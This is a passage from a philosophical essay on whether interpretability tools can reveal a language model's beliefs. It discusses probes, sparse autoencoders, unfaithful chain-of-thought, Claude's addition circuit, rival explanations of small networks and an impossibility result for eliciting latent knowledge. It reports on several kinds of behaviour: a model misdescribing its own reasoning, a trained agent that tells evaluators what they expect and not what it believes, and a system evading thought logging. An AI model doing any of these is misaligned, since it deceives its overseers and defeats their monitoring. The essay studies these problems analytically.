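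- Sparse auto-encoders translate activations into a much longer list, in which very few entries are active at once. For one Claude model, the list had 34 million entries, of which about 100 were active at a time and just under half seemed to have a recognisable meaning. When researchers amplified the entry for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. This method is better at finding concepts than propositions, and some entries may not even be concepts. An entry that is active whenever a model flatters someone doesn't show that the model has the concept of flattery.
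- Chain-of-thought methods get a model to write out its reasoning. The sentences already express propositions, and may mention goals and probabilities. But they often misdescribe the process that led to the answer, and they are likely to leave out a good deal of it.

### Four conditions for calling a state a belief

Even a very accurate probe may have found something other than a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

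- Accuracy: what the probe reads should mostly be true, on questions to which the model ought to know the answer.
- Coherence: a model that believes P should disbelieve "not P", and rephrasing a sentence shouldn't change the result. The probe should also work for combinations such as "P and Q".
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the state should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
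- Use: the model should use the state, as one uses a belief, to work out what to say.

Herrmann and Levinstein had found earlier that accuracy isn't enough. Other researchers had trained probes on sentences without negations, such as "Paris is the capital of France". When the pair added negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after some training on negations. The probes had apparently found something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences.

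Adding negations is easy, but other properties are harder to separate from truth. Researchers can only train a probe on settled facts, most of which are also widely believed and easy to check online. Coherence doesn't exclude all these alternatives either. Sentences that are true in some imaginary world are coherent, but a probe that picked them out would not show what the model believes about the real one. There is also some weak evidence against uniformity, since one study found that the direction for truth differed even between positive and negative statements about cities.

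To test whether a model uses an internal state as a belief, researchers can change the state and see how the output changes. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that reads that it is raining and has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple. If researchers push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, and it then chooses the newspaper, it was probably using that state as a belief. Such tests are difficult in general because nobody knows a model's overall method. True beliefs would help a model that was trying to deceive people as well as one that was trying to inform them, so researchers can't always predict how a change of belief should alter the output. A test can also miss a state that the model uses, because if the model stored the same information in two places, changing one might make no difference.

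### Whether the condition of use is a finding

Requiring that a system use a state for it to count as a belief would exclude attitudes that have no effects. Suppose a probe found a state that tracked truth accurately, coherently and across every subject, but changing that state never altered what the model said. Experiments could show that the state was unused, but not that it therefore wasn't a belief.

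Herrmann and Levinstein require that a model use a state for it to count as a belief, because everyday psychology and decision theory both treat beliefs as guides to action, and because they want beliefs to help explain why models succeed. But they are also choosing a concept that people will find useful. They say that a state which played the role of belief, but which we couldn't easily interpret or measure, would not count for their purposes. On that standard, inventing a better instrument could turn a state into a belief without changing anything in the model. So they exclude inert attitudes by stipulation, though it is a reasonable one. Someone who required only that a state carry the information could call the unused state a belief, just as one might say that the old classmate whose memory trace can't be retrieved still believes that his friend was called Konstantin.

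The requirement that beliefs do something doesn't imply that behaviour settles belief. Two agents could still produce the same behaviour from different beliefs, or one of them could produce it without any. For example, Block's lookup table and a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind could give all the same replies, although only the program has belief states to use.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

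No one can build Block's table, but *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two real networks that give the same outputs. Each takes the position of a point (its two coordinates and its distance from the centre) and returns a colour. Running either network on every point in a grid produces a picture of a skull. The picture therefore records the network's whole behavioural profile.

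The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from a set of 15. The site then made variations of the networks that drew them. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the first network into layers without changing what it computed. They gave a second network the same layout but random weights, and trained it in the usual way, by repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce its errors, until it drew a skull that looks identical to the first network's.

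The responses of each neuron, or unit, inside the networks also form a picture. In the first network, symmetrical patterns appear in the early layers, and particular neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The second has a disorderly patchwork that becomes symmetrical only in the final layer. Changing one weight in the first network may open the mouth or close an eye, while in the second it distorts the skull. Kumar and colleagues also combined neurons and changed many weights at once, to test whether the second network was equally orderly but spread its order over many neurons, and the difference remained. More generally, *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) treats representations as equivalent under observation when only a change to their parts would reveal that they differ.

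These networks resemble the modulo-4 counter and the toggle, which had the same profile but different organisations. Kumar and colleagues go further, saying that the first network "knows" that the skull is symmetrical and that the second is an imposter. They found that the first network uses the same weights to draw both sides, but drawing both sides in the same way is different from representing *that* they are alike, just as flattering someone is different from having the concept of flattery. Both networks only assign colours to points, so it is doubtful that either has beliefs.

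Changing a weight, like opening the counter's case to wire in a lamp, also alters the system rather than giving it an ordinary input. But when a system keeps learning, new examples are inputs that change its weights. Kumar and colleagues argue that a disorderly network will less easily learn related things, such as how to draw another face. If they are right, the internal difference between the two networks would make them behave differently after further training.

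Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models have similar disorder inside them, with several separate methods for what should be one skill. GPT-3, from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three trials out of three, but got the same sum wrong three times when it involved chickens, ducks and geese. This is weak evidence because the trials were few and the model is old. Kumar and colleagues add that better models may stop making such mistakes while the disorder remains.

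### How a model adds and how it says it adds

What a model says about its own method can also be wrong. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, made by their employer Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. One part of the process estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out the last digit, and together they give 95. The last-digit part uses a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that makes answers ending in 5 more likely. The same feature is active when the model works out the year of a citation or fills in a spreadsheet, so the model hasn't just memorised this sum.

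When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. It could have learned this explanation from the many written accounts of the method. A thought log that relied on the explanation would have recorded a step the model never took. Anthropic asks more generally whether a model's written reasoning reports the steps it took or gives a plausible argument for a conclusion it had already reached.

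A model that carried the 1 could give the same sum and the same explanation, so those two answers don't reveal which method a model used. The study undermines the practice of treating a model's description of its reasoning as direct evidence of that reasoning. But the mismatch doesn't show that Claude failed to understand addition. A shopkeeper may add prices by estimating the total and checking the last digit, and still describe the school method when asked how to add.

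### More than one explanation of the same network

Lindsey and colleagues explain addition by tracing a circuit, a set of connected parts that together produce a behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions another way to describe a mechanism, used in studies from the 1990s that sorted a network's internal states into groups and described the network as a finite automaton. The choice of groups can matter, since someone who grouped the equivalent states of the modulo-4 counter together would find only the toggle.

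Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, ask whether researchers who settle on one kind of explanation, and one standard for judging it, will arrive at a single answer. They trained networks small enough for them to check every candidate. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There is more than one way to calculate this:

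| Inputs | At least one is 1 | Both are 1 | Only the first is 1 | Only the second is 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | no | no | no | no | 0 |
| 0, 1 | yes | no | no | yes | 1 |
| 1, 0 | yes | no | yes | no | 1 |
| 1, 1 | yes | yes | no | no | 0 |

One algorithm for telling whether exactly one of two inputs is 1 checks that at least one is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether only the first is 1 or only the second is. To find out whether a network uses the first algorithm, a researcher can look for neurons that seem to record "both are 1" and copy their activity from a run on 1, 1 into a run on 1, 0. If the network uses that algorithm, it should now output 0, as it would if both inputs were 1. An algorithm passes this test perfectly if every such swap has the predicted effect.

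Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on their network, and both passed perfectly, each in several different parts of the network. They also tried the reverse order, first looking for circuits that could compute the function on their own and then interpreting the neurons in them. Many circuits gave the right output every time, and each had several acceptable interpretations.

Some of these rival explanations could be true together, since a network with spare neurons may compute the same thing twice. Others may differ only in labelling. For example, a neuron that is active when at least one input is 1 can equally be taken to indicate, when inactive, that neither is. The permutation argument relied on the same kind of freedom in assigning referents to words. Explanations that propose different algorithms for the same behaviour are a more serious problem for anyone who hopes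 inspection will reveal a single reason for an answer.

More measurement wouldn't help, because Méloux and colleagues already knew every weight. Either some stricter standard picks out the right explanation or there is no fact about which is right. They suggest that researchers could use stricter tests, or accept any explanation that lets them predict and control the network. The second option would often be enough for an engineer, but a representationalist still wouldn't know which beliefs the network had. Méloux and colleagues could also enumerate the explanations because their networks were tiny. Nobody can do the same for a large language model, so its rival explanations may be harder to find as well as harder to rule out.

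### Training a system to say what it believes

If researchers could read a system's beliefs reliably, they could also check whether it reports them honestly. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, ask whether training can produce an honest system without reading its beliefs. The difficult questions are about latent facts, which the trainers can't observe. In one example, a system receives measurements of temperature, rain and wind, and has to say whether the sun was shining.

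The model represents the situation as a diagram that includes the facts, the system's answer and the reward for that answer, with arrows showing what influences what. An agent is a rule that sets how to answer for each change in the probabilities of the facts, and it is robustly capable if it maximises expected reward under every such change. A second diagram represents the agent's beliefs and may differ from the true one. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the agent thinks most likely, given what it observes. The model assumes that the agent and its trainers divide the world into the same variables, that every question clearly refers to one of them, and that the agent is never wrong about what it observes.

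Friedl and colleagues consider an agent trained by an evaluator that rewards each answer matching the evaluator's best guess. They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent will give the evaluator's answer instead of its own. The proof also assumes, among other things, that the agent's answer affects nothing except its reward.

The second result, the impossibility theorem, concerns an evaluator that makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other conditions. If the training method might produce any agent that is robustly capable in training, it may produce one that says what the evaluator would say, rather than an honest one.

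The proof compares two goals. Imagine that engineers train a system to judge computer programs, using only programs whose faults they can spot. An agent that reports faults and an agent that predicts the engineers' verdicts will give the same answers and earn the same reward. Now give both of them a program with a fault too subtle for the engineers. The first says that it is faulty, and the second says that it is fine. Since nothing in training favoured one over the other, an indifferent method could have produced either. (The theorem about agents that contain world models doesn't help, because it takes the agent's goal as known, and here the goal is what is in doubt.)

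The theorem shows that good behaviour in training can leave open how an agent will behave later. It doesn't establish how likely the dishonest agent is. It also isn't a case of two agents with the same behavioural profile, because the honest agent and the predictor give different answers about the subtle fault.

Training might distinguish between mental states that produce the same behaviour if it used evidence from inside the system. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to provide this feedback. A probe might show that an agent represents a program as faulty while saying that it is fine, and training could then penalise the mismatch. But the engineers would have to train the probe on programs they can judge, and among those programs, the faulty ones are the same ones the engineers would call faulty. The probe could therefore detect the agent's representation of what the engineers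 would say instead of its representation of whether the program is faulty. Testing how the agent uses each representation might distinguish them, for instance by checking which one it relies on when it repairs a program. Even so, Chalmers warns that a sophisticated system could find ways to evade thought logging.

### Tropes and bare particulars from the inside

Looking inside a system might reveal a difference in beliefs about tropes that no behaviour would show. The lifelong liar believes in universals but would always talk like a believer in tropes. One machine could match him, and another could match a sincere believer in tropes. In the first machine, researchers might find a state representing that matching apples share one redness, reasoning that relied on that state, and a final step that turned each conclusion into what a believer in tropes would say. In the second, they might find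 neither the state nor the final step. A representationalist would then have good evidence that the machines had different beliefs despite having the same profile. The first machine's belief would also meet the condition of use, since it would contribute to each answer before the final step disguised it.

Whether a system uses one record for many objects is too simple a test of whether it believes in universals. Suppose one robot that sorts red balls stores a separate colour record for each ball, while another links every red ball to a single record. The second robot doesn't thereby believe in universals, because linking the balls to one record is different from representing them as having something in common. Similarly, someone who believes in tropes, and so thinks each apple has its own redness, can use the one word "red" for all her apples without giving up her theory.

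Examining the inside of a system would not reveal a difference only in *which* bare particular a thought is about. Suppose two identical computers replace the people who each named the bearer of their own apple's properties "Alf". The computers have the same weights and activations, so every probe gives the same reading for both.

Whether the two computers still have different attitudes depends on what fixes content. On causal theories, and on information theories that count a system's surroundings, the two names refer to different things. Chalmers allows an interpreter to use facts about the surroundings, which would help here because she could see which apple was in front of which computer. If only narrow content matters, or if content is identified by the relations between a system's internal states, the computers' attitudes are the same.

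Facts about the surroundings help only because the apples are in different places. Suppose instead that two worlds could match in every quality and differ only in which bare particular one apple has. A computer looking at that apple would have the same activations in both worlds, and every measurement of its surroundings would give the same result. If a causal theory is right, the computer's thought about Alf would still be about a different thing in each world, and no inspection of the computer or the apple could reveal which thing that was. If Dasgupta is right that there are no primitive individuals, the two worlds don't differ.
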